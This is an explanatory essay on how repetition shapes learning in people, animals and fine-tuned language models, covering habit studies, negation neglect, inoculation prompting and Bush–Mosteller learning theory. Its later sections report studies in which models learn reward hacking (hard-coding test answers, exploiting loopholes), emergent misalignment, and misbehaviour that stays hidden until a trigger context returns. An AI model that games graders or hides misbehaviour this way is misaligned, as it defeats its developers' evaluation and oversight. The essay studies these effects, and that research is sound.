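*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* reports another test of repetition against reward. Eric Legler and colleagues had 70 people steer a character through four moves on a five-by-five grid, 320 times, with six seconds for each attempt. Each square was worth points, and the aim was to finish as close as possible to a target total. The game highlighted one of the 36 possible routes as a default, which was among the best routes in only 44% of trials. The researchers chose targets that kept the default's value the same in both halves of the experiment, so someone seeking only reward should have used it equally often in each.

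People used it in 53.3% of trials in the first half and 55.2% in the second. That difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and chance could plausibly explain it (p = 0.055). They did settle on fewer routes, but those who narrowed their choices most also tended to improve their scores most, which suggests they had learned which routes were good.

The evidence for a repetition bias comes from the equations instead. Legler and colleagues gave every route a starting count, added one each time a person used it, and multiplied the route's share of the total count by a term for its expected reward. If the starting count is 1, ten uses make a route eleven times as likely as an unused one with the same expected reward. If it is 100, ten uses make it only 10% more likely. This is the proportional rule from the line-drawing example, under which practice alone leaves average frequencies unchanged.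 But combined with reward, the count can magnify an advantage. In one simulation, in trials where the default's reward was relatively high, its use rose from about 30% early on to about 70% at the end.

Across the whole group, this model predicted choices better than a model with a fixed preference for the default and a model with no preference. It was the best model for 27 people and about as good as the others for the remaining 43, who showed little repetition bias. Among the 27, use of the default rose from 46.2% to 51.6%. That rise is weaker evidence than it looks because Legler and colleagues selected these people by how well a repetition model fitted them.

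Raw counts can nevertheless miss a bias towards repetition. In *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox of sequential choice bias*, 34 observers made a series of perceptual judgements and repeated their previous answer 50.6% of the time, which is no different from chance. The paper then separates the influence of the previous answer from that of the evidence behind it. Giving an answer made observers more likely to repeat it in 31 of the 34 cases. The earlier evidence had the opposite effect, so the two cancelled out in the raw count.

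### Arms, thumbs and dopamine

Movement studies are a cleaner test, because an experimenter can make people repeat something that doesn't affect success. In 2010 Jörn Diedrichsen and colleagues asked people to reach for a wide bar, so that a reach slightly to one side did as well as any other. A robot guided some of the reaches 8° away from the usual direction. When people moved freely again, their reaches shifted towards the direction the robot had used. Researchers call this effect of repetition use-dependent learning.

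An older experiment, by Joseph Classen and colleagues in 1998, tested involuntary movements. Magnetic pulses over the brain's motor cortex made a person's thumb twitch in a consistent direction. The person then practised moving it in a different direction, and for some minutes afterwards the pulses tended to move the thumb in the practised direction. Thorndike might have missed an effect this brief, because he compared whole sessions of line-drawing. Neither this experiment nor the newer one shows that repetition can establish a lasting preference between actions.

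If the brain has a learning rule for repetition, it should also have an error signal for that rule. Neuroscientists usually describe dopamine as signalling reward prediction errors, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to go left or right in response to a sound, and recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Dopamine there followed the movement, not the reward, and behaved like an action prediction error. Collingwood later fitted competing equations to the recordings and also found that action prediction errors described them better than reward prediction errors did.

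When Greenstreet and colleagues silenced the region in expert mice, performance collapsed, according to Neuroscience News' *Two Learning Systems in the Brain Reveal How Habits Are Formed*. The team proposes that mice first learn by reward and later rely on stored pairings of sound and action. Silencing alone could not establish this, since a mouse that can no longer use the sound would fail too. The recordings and dopamine manipulations provide more of the evidence.

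Their simulations also show that action prediction errors alone cannot teach the task. A mouse that starts by guessing makes correct and wrong turns equally often, so a rule that strengthens repeated actions does not favour the correct turn. Once reward has made the correct turn more common, the same rule can make it persist.

### Can reward explain the repetition after all?

A person who learns more from good results than from bad ones will tend to repeat choices, even if repetition itself strengthens nothing. Suppose two options each give 1 point half the time and nothing otherwise, and a learner moves its estimate of an option's value three-tenths of the way towards a good result but only one-tenth of the way towards a bad one. The estimate for an option the learner keeps trying will hover around 0.75, although the option's true value is 0.5. If estimates start at 0.5, the estimate for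 an equally good option that the learner has barely tried will stay near 0.5, so the learner sticks with the first.

Stefano Palminteri refitted the data from nine earlier experiments with a model that included both explanations. Adding a repetition term reduced the estimated asymmetry but did not remove it. Both mechanisms therefore seem to be present, and a study that includes only one is likely to overestimate its effect. This objection largely does not apply to Nebe's shapes, because each shape was always worth the same number of points, so an estimate of its value would become accurate at any learning rate. Nebe and colleagues also excluded people who could not report the values afterwards.

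The shapes are open to a different objection. The frequently chosen 5-point shape was also usually the better of the two on the screen, and people may remember it as the better option. In the test, people still preferred higher-value shapes to lower-value ones, so Nebe and colleagues can rule out that people judged only by such comparisons, but they cannot so easily rule out that people judged partly by them. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* addresses this problem with 15 datasets in which people met familiar options in new combinations. It tests explanations based on rescaled rewards against one based on repetition, and favours repetition.

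Practised actions are also easier, and ease may itself be a reward. Players in Legler's game have six seconds to plan four moves, so a reward-seeker who dislikes effort would reuse a familiar route because it takes less planning. Faster responses to familiar shapes fit this explanation as well as they fit habit. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to measure the effort and pay people enough to offset it. Classen's thumb twitches are harder to explain this way because they were involuntary.

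Long training often fails to produce habits in people, although if H rises with every repetition, people who have practised for days should be less sensitive to a devalued reward than people who have practised for an hour. According to Nebe and colleagues, only one laboratory study had made people insensitive to a devalued reward by training them longer, and two larger studies could not replicate it. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits.

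The usual explanation for failing to find habits in people is that people override their habits when they have time to think. In studies that require a response within about 600 milliseconds, people do make the old response after the correct one has changed. Collingwood fitted a model to one such dataset, from Robert Hardwick and colleagues, and found that habits learned from action prediction errors best described most participants' behaviour. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers can attribute any failure to find a habit to giving participants too much time.

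If an animal keeps working for a devalued reward, that does not prove it has formed a habit, either. *Model-based control can give rise to devaluation-insensitive choice* shows in simulations that an animal that only plans ahead could behave this way if it treats training and the devaluation as separate situations. It would know that the food makes it ill in one situation but not apply this in the other. Nebe and colleagues found no evidence that different laboratory measures of habit agreed with one another, or with people's reports of their habits at home, so researchers may be using "habit" to mean several different things.

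In 2025 Anne Collins examined how much apparent learning from reward really is learning from reward. She reanalysed seven datasets in which people learned by trial and error which response went with which picture. The best explanation combined working memory, which holds a few recent outcomes in mind, with a slow habit-like process that strengthens the response a person makes to a picture whether or not it was correct. When there are few pictures, people can use memory to choose the right answers, and the habit process strengthens those responses. When there are too many to remember, it can strengthen mistakes. Neither process is ordinary reinforcement learning, but together they can produce behaviour that looks very much like it.

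Miller, Legler and Collins each built models that combine a learning rule that ignores reward with another process that uses it, then tested whether the first rule was needed to explain the behaviour of animals or people. A network trained with GRPO has no such rule unless a developer adds one. Its updates depend on advantages and perhaps a KL penalty, so a habit in a rat or a student is no reason to expect one in the network. Supervised fine-tuning is much closer to the habit equation, because its imitation updates also ignore reward.

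## Training on the same output again, including outputs marked as wrong

An imitation update with a small enough step always makes its text likelier. How much likelier depends on how likely the text already was.

Suppose a chatbot introduces its answers with the kettle phrase 10% of the time and with "therefore" the other 90%, and that the two logits are again the weights. A developer repeatedly fine-tunes it on the kettle phrase with a step size of 0.5. If p is the phrase's current probability, the gradient is 1 − p for its own logit and −(1 − p) for the other, so each update raises the phrase's logit relative to the other by 0.5 × 2 × (1 − p) = 1 − p.

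| Updates so far | Probability of the kettle phrase | Push from the next update (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The probability climbs fastest near the middle of its range, where softmax responds most to a change in the logits, but each update changes the logits less than the one before. Five updates take the phrase from 10% to 72%, and reaching 99% takes about a hundred. The loss that SFT reduces, which is −log p for a single output, falls by 0.76 on the first update and by 0.11 on the fifth.

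Few datasets contain only one phrase. If 30% of the training answers have the kettle phrase and 70% have "therefore", the average push is proportional to 0.30 − p. The phrase then grows only until the chatbot uses it 30% of the time, however often the developer repeats the dataset. Habit strength in Miller's model levels off in the same way. (If the chatbot wrote the answers itself and nobody filtered them, the phrase's share of the data is p on average, and there is no push either way.)

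A real network can also learn which questions came with the kettle phrase, then use the phrase every time on those questions and hardly ever elsewhere. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether repetition will teach a network something general or only the training examples.

### What repeated examples teach

Developers call one pass through a dataset an epoch, and many avoid running more than a few because a new example provides information that an old one doesn't. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested this by fixing the number of updates at 51,200 and varying the number of distinct examples. The examples were long worked solutions and answers written by other models. They then evaluated the trained models on competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions.

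| Epochs × examples | Training tokens Olmo3-7B predicts correctly | Test score, Olmo3-7B | Test score, Qwen3-8B | Test score, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 × 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 × 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

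Olmo scored more than twice as high after sixteen passes over 3,200 examples as after one pass over 51,200. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the step size that worked best for the single pass, so the comparison, if anything, favoured fresh data.

The gains stop at about the time the network has memorised its examples. This fits the arithmetic, since a push of 1 − p shrinks to zero as p approaches 1, but it doesn't explain why the two Qwen models then get worse. The number of updates was fixed, so training for 128 epochs meant using only 400 examples, and the decline may come from the lack of variety rather than the repetition.

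Repetition strengthened, in large part, the models' tendency to finish their answers. After one epoch, the models finished only 24% of their answers before running out of space, so they could get at most 24% right. After 32 epochs, they finished about 89%. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the network already had, but they leave the mechanism as an open problem.

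Kopiczko and colleagues also split one set of solutions by whether the final answer was right, and trained a separate copy of Olmo on each half. After 16 epochs, the copy trained on wrong solutions scored 29.3% on the science questions, compared with 23.4% for the copy trained on right ones. Their mathematics scores were within three points of each other. Most of the tokens in a long wrong solution probably belong to sensible steps that are worth copying. The researchers' own explanation is that the wrong solutions may have come from harder problems.

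Repetition has harmful effects that an ordinary test score can miss. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems and compared the network after 3 and 10 epochs. On school mathematics of the kind it had trained on, accuracy was 75.6% after 3 epochs and 76.4% after 10. But perplexity on the reference solutions, which rises as the network assigns lower probability to each token, was about four and a half times as high after 10 epochs. The network had learned particular ways of reaching an answer and assigned less probability to other valid ones.

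That made it somewhat brittle. Its average accuracy on less familiar problem sets fell from 60.2% to 58.1%, and when Ruan and colleagues added a harmless opening such as "Today, we'll work through this problem together", it went from doing better than the earlier network to doing worse. Its answers also became less varied. These losses are small for seven extra epochs, but they didn't show up on the familiar test.

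The number of useful epochs varies between training runs. Kopiczko and colleagues cite research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which found that a few passes over the same text worked almost as well as fresh text and that further passes added little. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites a small language model, SmolLM2, whose developers saw an early plateau when they repeated mathematics data for about ten epochs. Ruan and colleagues found that larger steps bring on memorisation sooner, so ten epochs in one training run may have as much effect as twenty in another.

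### When the text comes with a warning

Nobody had labelled the wrong solutions as wrong. If each had begun with a warning that its answer was mistaken, a careful human student would presumably have read it differently. SFT would train the network to reproduce both the warning and the mistake, so the network might learn to make such mistakes only after a warning, or it might learn to make them without one too.

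Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, tested this with six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true. They added several sentences before and after each document, warning that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it.

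They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on the documents for each claim. Each copy then answered 50 questions of four kinds, some designed to detect whether it was only repeating the claim. The belief rate is the share of answers in which the model treated the claim as true.

| Condition | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuned on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
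| Fine-tuned on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings placed in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 15.3% |

The warnings made almost no difference to what the network learned. Adding another warning immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim also made little difference. The same network mostly rejected the claims when it had the documents in its prompt, so it was able to use the warnings, and the failure arose in the training updates.

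Other labels worked no better. When Mayne and colleagues marked documents as fiction, or gave the claim a 3% probability of being true, a smaller Qwen model's belief in the claim still rose from 12% to above 97% in every case. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 showed the effect too. Adding the true version of events, such as the name of the sprinter who won, worked better, but belief was still 39.9%.

Moving the negation into the claim did work. When the documents were written around sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief fell to 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other. The 7% was for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, was a dentist. The fine-tuned network's answers to open questions matched the documents, which said he was not, but it still tended to fill in "dentist" when completing a sentence. When Mayne and colleagues removed the words about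 dentistry from the loss, so that no update copied them, the rate fell to 1.6%. Copying the two terms together was apparently enough to link them, even though every sentence negated the link.

Warnings can fail for behaviour as well as for facts. Mayne and colleagues wrote chat transcripts in which an assistant behaved badly, and put a notice above each one that a model should not respond like this. After training on them, Qwen3-30B-A3B misbehaved about as often as a copy trained on similar transcripts without the notices, especially on questions close to the training examples. Some other models did not show this, so the finding is weaker than the one about facts.

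Thorndike claimed that a punished answer still gains strength from occurring. This is doubtful as a claim about his subjects, but it is a fair description of these networks. One difference is that his subjects heard "wrong" as a consequence of their answer, while here the word is only part of the training text.

### Why would a network ignore the warning?

Mayne and colleagues showed that a network can represent a claim as false and still predict the documents about it. They first trained a model on heavily annotated documents about an eruption of Vesuvius in 2015, together with 150 questions whose answers denied the eruption or did not mention it. The model learned to deny the eruption, and its loss on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same drop as without the extra answers. When they removed the extra answers and continued training, the model's belief in the eruption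 quickly rose.

So two solutions fit the documents equally well, and training drifts to the one in which the claim is true. Mayne and colleagues call this an inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference among solutions that fit the data. They acknowledge that this is a partial explanation. It describes which solution training favours but not why. The drift was strongest for the more plausible claims, which suggests that training favours whichever solution needs the smaller change to what the network already represents.

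Networks do represent negation. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, could separate true from false negated statements almost perfectly, even in two base models that answered "False" nearly every time. But a probe trained on plain statements about cities and countries got the negated ones backwards, because it tracked whether the city and the country belonged together and ignored the "not". A network can therefore represent negation while its more general representation of truth follows association. These results concern negation inside a sentence, where Mayne and colleagues' fine-tuning mostly worked, so they are at best a hint about the cause.

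There is also some evidence that training on documents changes more than what a network recites. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured an internal signal of falsity as a model processed a statement. In the original model, the signal averaged 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. After fine-tuning on documents that asserted one of the false facts, the signal was 0.006 for that fact but still 0.324 for other false facts. The experiment did not test warnings, but it makes it less likely that high belief rates reflect only what a network recites.

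One objection is that language models correctly identify Harry Potter as fictional, although the novels carry no warnings. But pretraining text also contains many documents that discuss Harry Potter as a series of books, and Mayne and colleagues' training documents were not accompanied by anything similar. In an unpublished trial, they mixed documents asserting a claim with an equal number that denied it within the sentence, and belief in the more outlandish claims ended up near zero. They also trained each of their main models on a dataset devoted to a single claim, using LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights. Pretraining differs in both respects, so the result may not carry over to it.

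### Labels and instructions that do change what is learned

Labelling text as good or bad has worked in pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared five ways of keeping offensive language, personal information and bad code out of a model's output, and conditional training worked best. A scoring program rated each segment of the training text, and the researchers put a "good" token before segments that scored above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. In testing, they began each prompt with the "good" token and stopped the model from writing the "bad" one, as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes.

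This helped even though the network also learned to copy the bad text, with w = 1. Two differences from the Sheeran documents seem important. First, the network had plenty of text of both kinds, so it could lower its loss by using the label to predict what came next. Second, the test supplied the "good" token, whereas Mayne and colleagues asked their questions with no label, so the answers depended on what the network had learned about the world in general.

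A newer method asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training instructions. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns to do both. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it at test time, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the added instruction was to use capitals, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

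They then tried it on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour, but the model kept the narrow habit. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar drop, from about 7% to 0.3% or less, in three models with 6.9 billion weights.

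Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, studied reward hacking, which means satisfying the grader without doing the task. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to the visible test. When the training prompts included an instruction asking for code that passes only that test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems properly than a copy trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also outperformed the original model, so it had apparently learned to write working code from examples of cheating.

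### What decides between the two

The notice "a model should not respond like this" failed for Qwen3-30B-A3B, while "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked for GPT-4.1. A human reader would probably expect the reverse. The push of 1 − p may explain this. If an instruction to answer in Spanish raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 0.10 to 0.90, the push falls from 0.90 to 0.10, and the network has little left to learn. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the network to change its behaviour in general.

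A warning that a story is fabricated doesn't help a model predict that the story will be about Ed Sheeran and a sprint. The story's words are presumably almost as surprising after the warning as without it, so training on them still has to store the claim in the weights. An informal experiment by Mayne and colleagues, not included in their paper, fits this account well. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, left that paragraph out of the loss, and trained the model to produce the whole document in reply. The model did not come to believe the claim at all. The paragraph had already supplied the information, but it also turned the document into something written on request, which may also have helped prevent the belief.

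The placebo tests support the same conclusion. Tan and colleagues compared two nearly identical instructions, and only the one that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code reduced the wider misbehaviour. They also taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A similar test with Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction drew out the unwanted behaviour before training. In four out of five cases, this predicted how well the instruction would protect against that behaviour, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

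In the fifth case, the Qwen-2-7B base model, none of the instructions drew out any cheating beforehand, but some still protected against it. Three other instructions strongly drew out sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistakes, but gave little protection. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was enough to make an effective instruction fail. The surprise account is therefore a good guide but clearly incomplete.

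An instruction can reverse the push towards misbehaviour, not just reduce it. The average push depends on the behaviour's share of the data minus p, so it turns negative if the instruction makes the model misbehave more often than the training examples do. One member of Wichers's project came round to a similar view in a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, the post announcing the work. On this view, the method works by making the prompted model behave worse than the data, so that training doesn't strengthen a cheating character.

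A second mechanism is at work. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) shows that any fixed text in the training prompt, even an arbitrary one, can tie what the model learns to that text. When the text is removed, the behaviour disappears, including behaviour the developer wanted to keep. Riché and Warncke found that rewording the instruction from one example to the next sometimes restored the wanted traits, but also often weakened the suppression of the unwanted ones. It is unclear why the claims in Mayne and colleagues' documents did not become tied to the warnings in this way.

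If an instruction mainly ties a behaviour to a context, the model still has the behaviour and should show it again when the context returns. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies when the question used the same formatting as those answers. They then trained ten copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these gave the name in at most 1% of replies when the instruction was removed. When it was restored, the nine copies where inoculation had worked gave the name in close to 100% of replies.

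The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought Hitler back at a substantial rate, which is negation neglect in a prompt. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did the same in some copies. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the label for bad behaviour and found that negating the instruction often still drew the behaviour out, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. A prompt seems to count as similar to the training context when it puts the network in a similar internal state. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared these states and found that their similarity predicted the return of a suppressed behaviour better than similarity of wording or meaning did. This result is a correlation, and it covers two behaviours in one family of models.

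Harmless examples in the training data can hide a behaviour in the same way. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat, it gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a prompt asked it to format its answers as code, it did so 25% of the time. Repeated training had greatly strengthened the misbehaviour, but a developer who tested only the standard questions would have seen almost no effect.

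### Whose text it is

This suggests that the same instruction should work better when the model wrote the training text under that instruction, because the model should then find the text unsurprising. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with confidently wrong answers to trivia questions. They trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers and another on a different model's, using the same instruction for writing and training. When they used that instruction with unrelated questions, the copy trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the other copy. Under similar or opposite instructions, the copy trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers. The advantage of training on a model's own answers was also large for DeepSeek-V3.1, but not for Qwen3-32B.

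It may also explain a puzzle that *Alex Mallen's shortform* points out. Anthropic found that a general instruction permitting misbehaviour worked well in reinforcement learning (RL), whereas Wichers and colleagues, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), needed instructions describing the exact kind of cheating. In RL, the model writes its outputs under the same instruction it is trained with, so if a cheat appears, even a vague instruction has made it likely enough to occur. In SFT, somebody else chose the cheat, and a vague instruction may do little to make that cheat likely. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives an extreme example of how closely training can tie a behaviour to its instruction. Two Qwen models told about a loophole exploited it nearly 100% of the time during training, but almost never did so after the experimenters removed the sentence describing it.

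By contrast, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and found that this did not protect it from wider misalignment when it later learned to hack. A general opinion that hacking is acceptable would not make a particular hack in a given program much less surprising to the model.

Even when inoculation removes a bad habit, it may not teach the model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models inoculated against agreeing with a user's false claim rarely corrected the claim.

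### Right answers that taught cheating

Inoculation keeps the training text and changes the prompt. Researchers call the general procedure recontextualization: a model writes its answers under one prompt and then trains on them under another. The prompt can change in either direction. If the model writes under an ordinary prompt and trains under one that asks for cheating, the effect should resemble inoculation. Tan and colleagues cite a separate study by Ariana Azarbal's group that found recontextualization reduced this kind of cheating in RL.

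In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini only on solutions that did not cheat. They first gave the model programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so only a program that special-cased that test could pass them all. The prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and the model cheated 28% of the time. The researchers discarded those answers. They sampled ten answers per problem to find an honest one, checked the results with a second model and by hand, and kept 146 solutions. For training, they removed the encouragement to cheat from the prompt.

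After training, the model cheated more on new problems of the same kind. A copy trained on the same solutions with the original prompt left in place cheated less. Every final answer in both datasets was honest, so the difference came from the prompt.

The cheating prompt had affected the written reasoning that accompanied the honest solutions. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one test was wrong. In one passage, the model wrote about building a workaround for the incorrect test, then chose to write the proper solution first. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that the updates strengthened the reasoning about cheating along with the honest code.

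The push of 1 − p can explain why the reasoning would outweigh the honest code. Suppose that, under the plain prompt, a remark about getting past the tests has a probability of 0.10 and the honest code that follows has a probability of 0.90. The remark then gets nine times the push. Under the original prompt, the remark was already likely, so it gets a much smaller push. If a model already cheats often, honest code is less likely and should get a larger push. Azarbal and colleagues' results with other models fit this. Training on the same 146 solutions under the plain prompt increased cheating in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. All of these models cheated more after this training than after training with the original prompt.

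In another of their comparisons, training on honest solutions under the plain prompt produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on solutions that all cheated. This is less impressive than it sounds because, as a commenter pointed out, the ordinary training kept the prompt that encouraged cheating, which in effect inoculated the model. The model cheated most when they trained it on the cheating solutions under the plain prompt.

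Hidden signals might also play a part, since a model can sometimes pick up a trait from text written by another copy of itself, even when the text shows no obvious sign of that trait. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the solutions, but it appeared in the other models too, so hidden signals between identical copies can't be the whole cause. All the evidence comes from one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. Training on the honest code alone would isolate the effect of the reasoning. Readers suggested this experiment, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that it was well worth running.

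## When every output earns the same reward

In the fine-tuning experiments, somebody chose the text the network copied, so repetition always came with selection. To isolate repetition, suppose a model writes its own outputs and every one earns a reward of 1. In plain REINFORCE, w is then 1 every time, and each update makes the sampled output more likely. The model samples its common outputs more often than its rare ones, but on average this doesn't make the common outputs more likely relative to the rare ones.

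Suppose a model has two possible outputs, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The two logits are again the weights, and the step size is 0.5. If the model writes A, the gradient is 0.4 for A's logit and −0.4 for B's, so A's lead over B grows by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it writes B, the gradient is −0.6 for A's logit and 0.6 for B's, so A's lead shrinks by 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6.

| Output sampled | Chance | Change in A's lead | A's probability afterwards |
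|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.45 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.595 |

A gets more pushes and B gets bigger ones, and the two effects cancel exactly. (A's average probability falls slightly, from 0.6 to 0.595, because softmax turns a change in the logits into less probability the closer an output is to certainty. The fall shrinks roughly with the square of the step size, and it works against the common output.)

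The cancellation holds for any network and any number of outputs. The gradient of log π(y|x) equals the gradient of π(y|x) divided by π(y|x). Averaging over the model's own samples multiplies each output's term by π(y|x), which undoes the division:

sum over y of π(y|x) × gradient of log π(y|x) = sum over y of the gradient of π(y|x) = gradient of 1 = 0

The last step works because the probabilities always add up to one, so changing the weights can't alter their sum, and the gradient of that sum is zero. Multiplying it by a constant reward still gives zero. If every output earned a reward of −5, each update would make the sampled output less likely, but the average update would still be zero. For the same reason, a developer can subtract a fixed baseline from every reward without changing the average update.

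One SFT step on the model's own samples is the same case, since SFT also sets w to 1, provided the samples are unaltered and fresh. If the developer draws them at a temperature of 0.5, a common setting that favours likely outputs, A makes up 69% of the text instead of 60%, and training pushes the model towards A. Reusing samples can also shift the model. If seven of ten samples happen to be A, the first step uses an unbiased draw, but further steps on the same ten push the model towards 70%, as with any fixed dataset.

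### What a group baseline removes

When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, which removes even the pushes from individual answers. Only a KL penalty, if there is one, can still change the policy. If a chatbot gets a question right every time, GRPO will not strengthen the kettle phrase through that question, even if the phrase appears in every answer.

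A less accurate baseline cancels only part of the reward. If a critic predicts a reward of 0.7 and every output earns 1, then w is 0.3, and each sampled output still becomes a little more likely until the critic learns to predict 1.

Most training batches also contain groups with both right and wrong answers. In these groups, the baseline does not stop a neutral phrase from becoming more or less common by chance. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the squares of the outputs' weights in each mixed group average exactly 1. If the phrase is unrelated to correctness, the average push on it is still zero, but the random variation in that push is as large as with a constant reward of 1 and no baseline. The two-output example is therefore a reasonable model of how a neutral habit changes in ordinary training, even though ordinary rewards vary.

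### Where a single run ends up

An average of zero describes many training runs, but a developer usually has only one. In the 1950s, mathematical psychologists used a model of animal learning to work out what happens in a single run. Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, applied this model to rats in a T-shaped maze, dogs learning to avoid something unpleasant, and people memorising words or choosing between two options.

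In the version relevant here, each reward moves the probability of the rewarded response a fixed fraction of the way to 1, and an unrewarded response changes nothing. Computer scientists call this the linear reward-inaction rule. It is one of a set of algorithms that mathematical psychologists developed independently, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*. When every response earns a reward, the rule is the same as the habit equation in Miller's model, with habit strength used directly as the probability of responding.

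Suppose the fraction is 0.2 and the animal chooses A with probability 0.6. A rewarded A raises the probability to 0.68, and a rewarded B lowers it to 0.48. The average is 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.6, so the probability stays the same on average, whereas with softmax it fell slightly.

Yet no run stays near 0.6, because each response moves the probability unless it is already 0 or 1. Karlin (1953), in *Some Random Walks Arising in Learning Models. I*, proved that the runs end up concentrated at those two points. When both responses have the same learning rate, the chance of ending at 1 equals A's starting probability. Norman (1968), in *On the Linear Model with Two Absorbing Barriers*, extended this to responses that are rewarded only some of the time, provided that both are rewarded equally often. The chance matches the starting probability because the average across runs stays at 0.6.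 If every run eventually reaches 0 or 1, then 60% of them must reach 1 to keep that average.

In 40% of runs of this kind, the initially rarer response takes over, which the law of exercise doesn't predict. A single run still looks very much like the law of exercise, so to tell the difference an experimenter has to repeat the training from the same starting point and count how often each response takes over.

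Findeisen (1980) analysed models of experiments in which every response is reinforced, and took "learning" to mean that the responses converge. By that standard, an animal that drifts into always turning left has learned, although turning left was never better than turning right.

The learning rate sets how long this takes. We can measure how far a run is from settling on one output by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of A. Norman's equations imply that, with equal rewards, each trial multiplies this quantity on average by one minus the square of the learning rate. The average therefore halves about every 17 trials at a learning rate of 0.2, and about every 1,700 at 0.02.

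Norman also calculated how many times the animal switches between responses before it settles. The figures below assume that A starts at 0.6.

| Learning rate | Rewards | Expected number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Always, for both | 9.6 |
| 0.02 | Always, for both | 1,176 |
| 0.02 | Always for B, half the time for A | about 120 |

At the lower learning rate, training settles on one output roughly ten times sooner when the rewards differ than when they are equal. Lowering the learning rate makes training extremely unlikely to end at A if B earns more, but if both earn the same, it delays the outcome without changing the odds.

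### Why softmax runs linger

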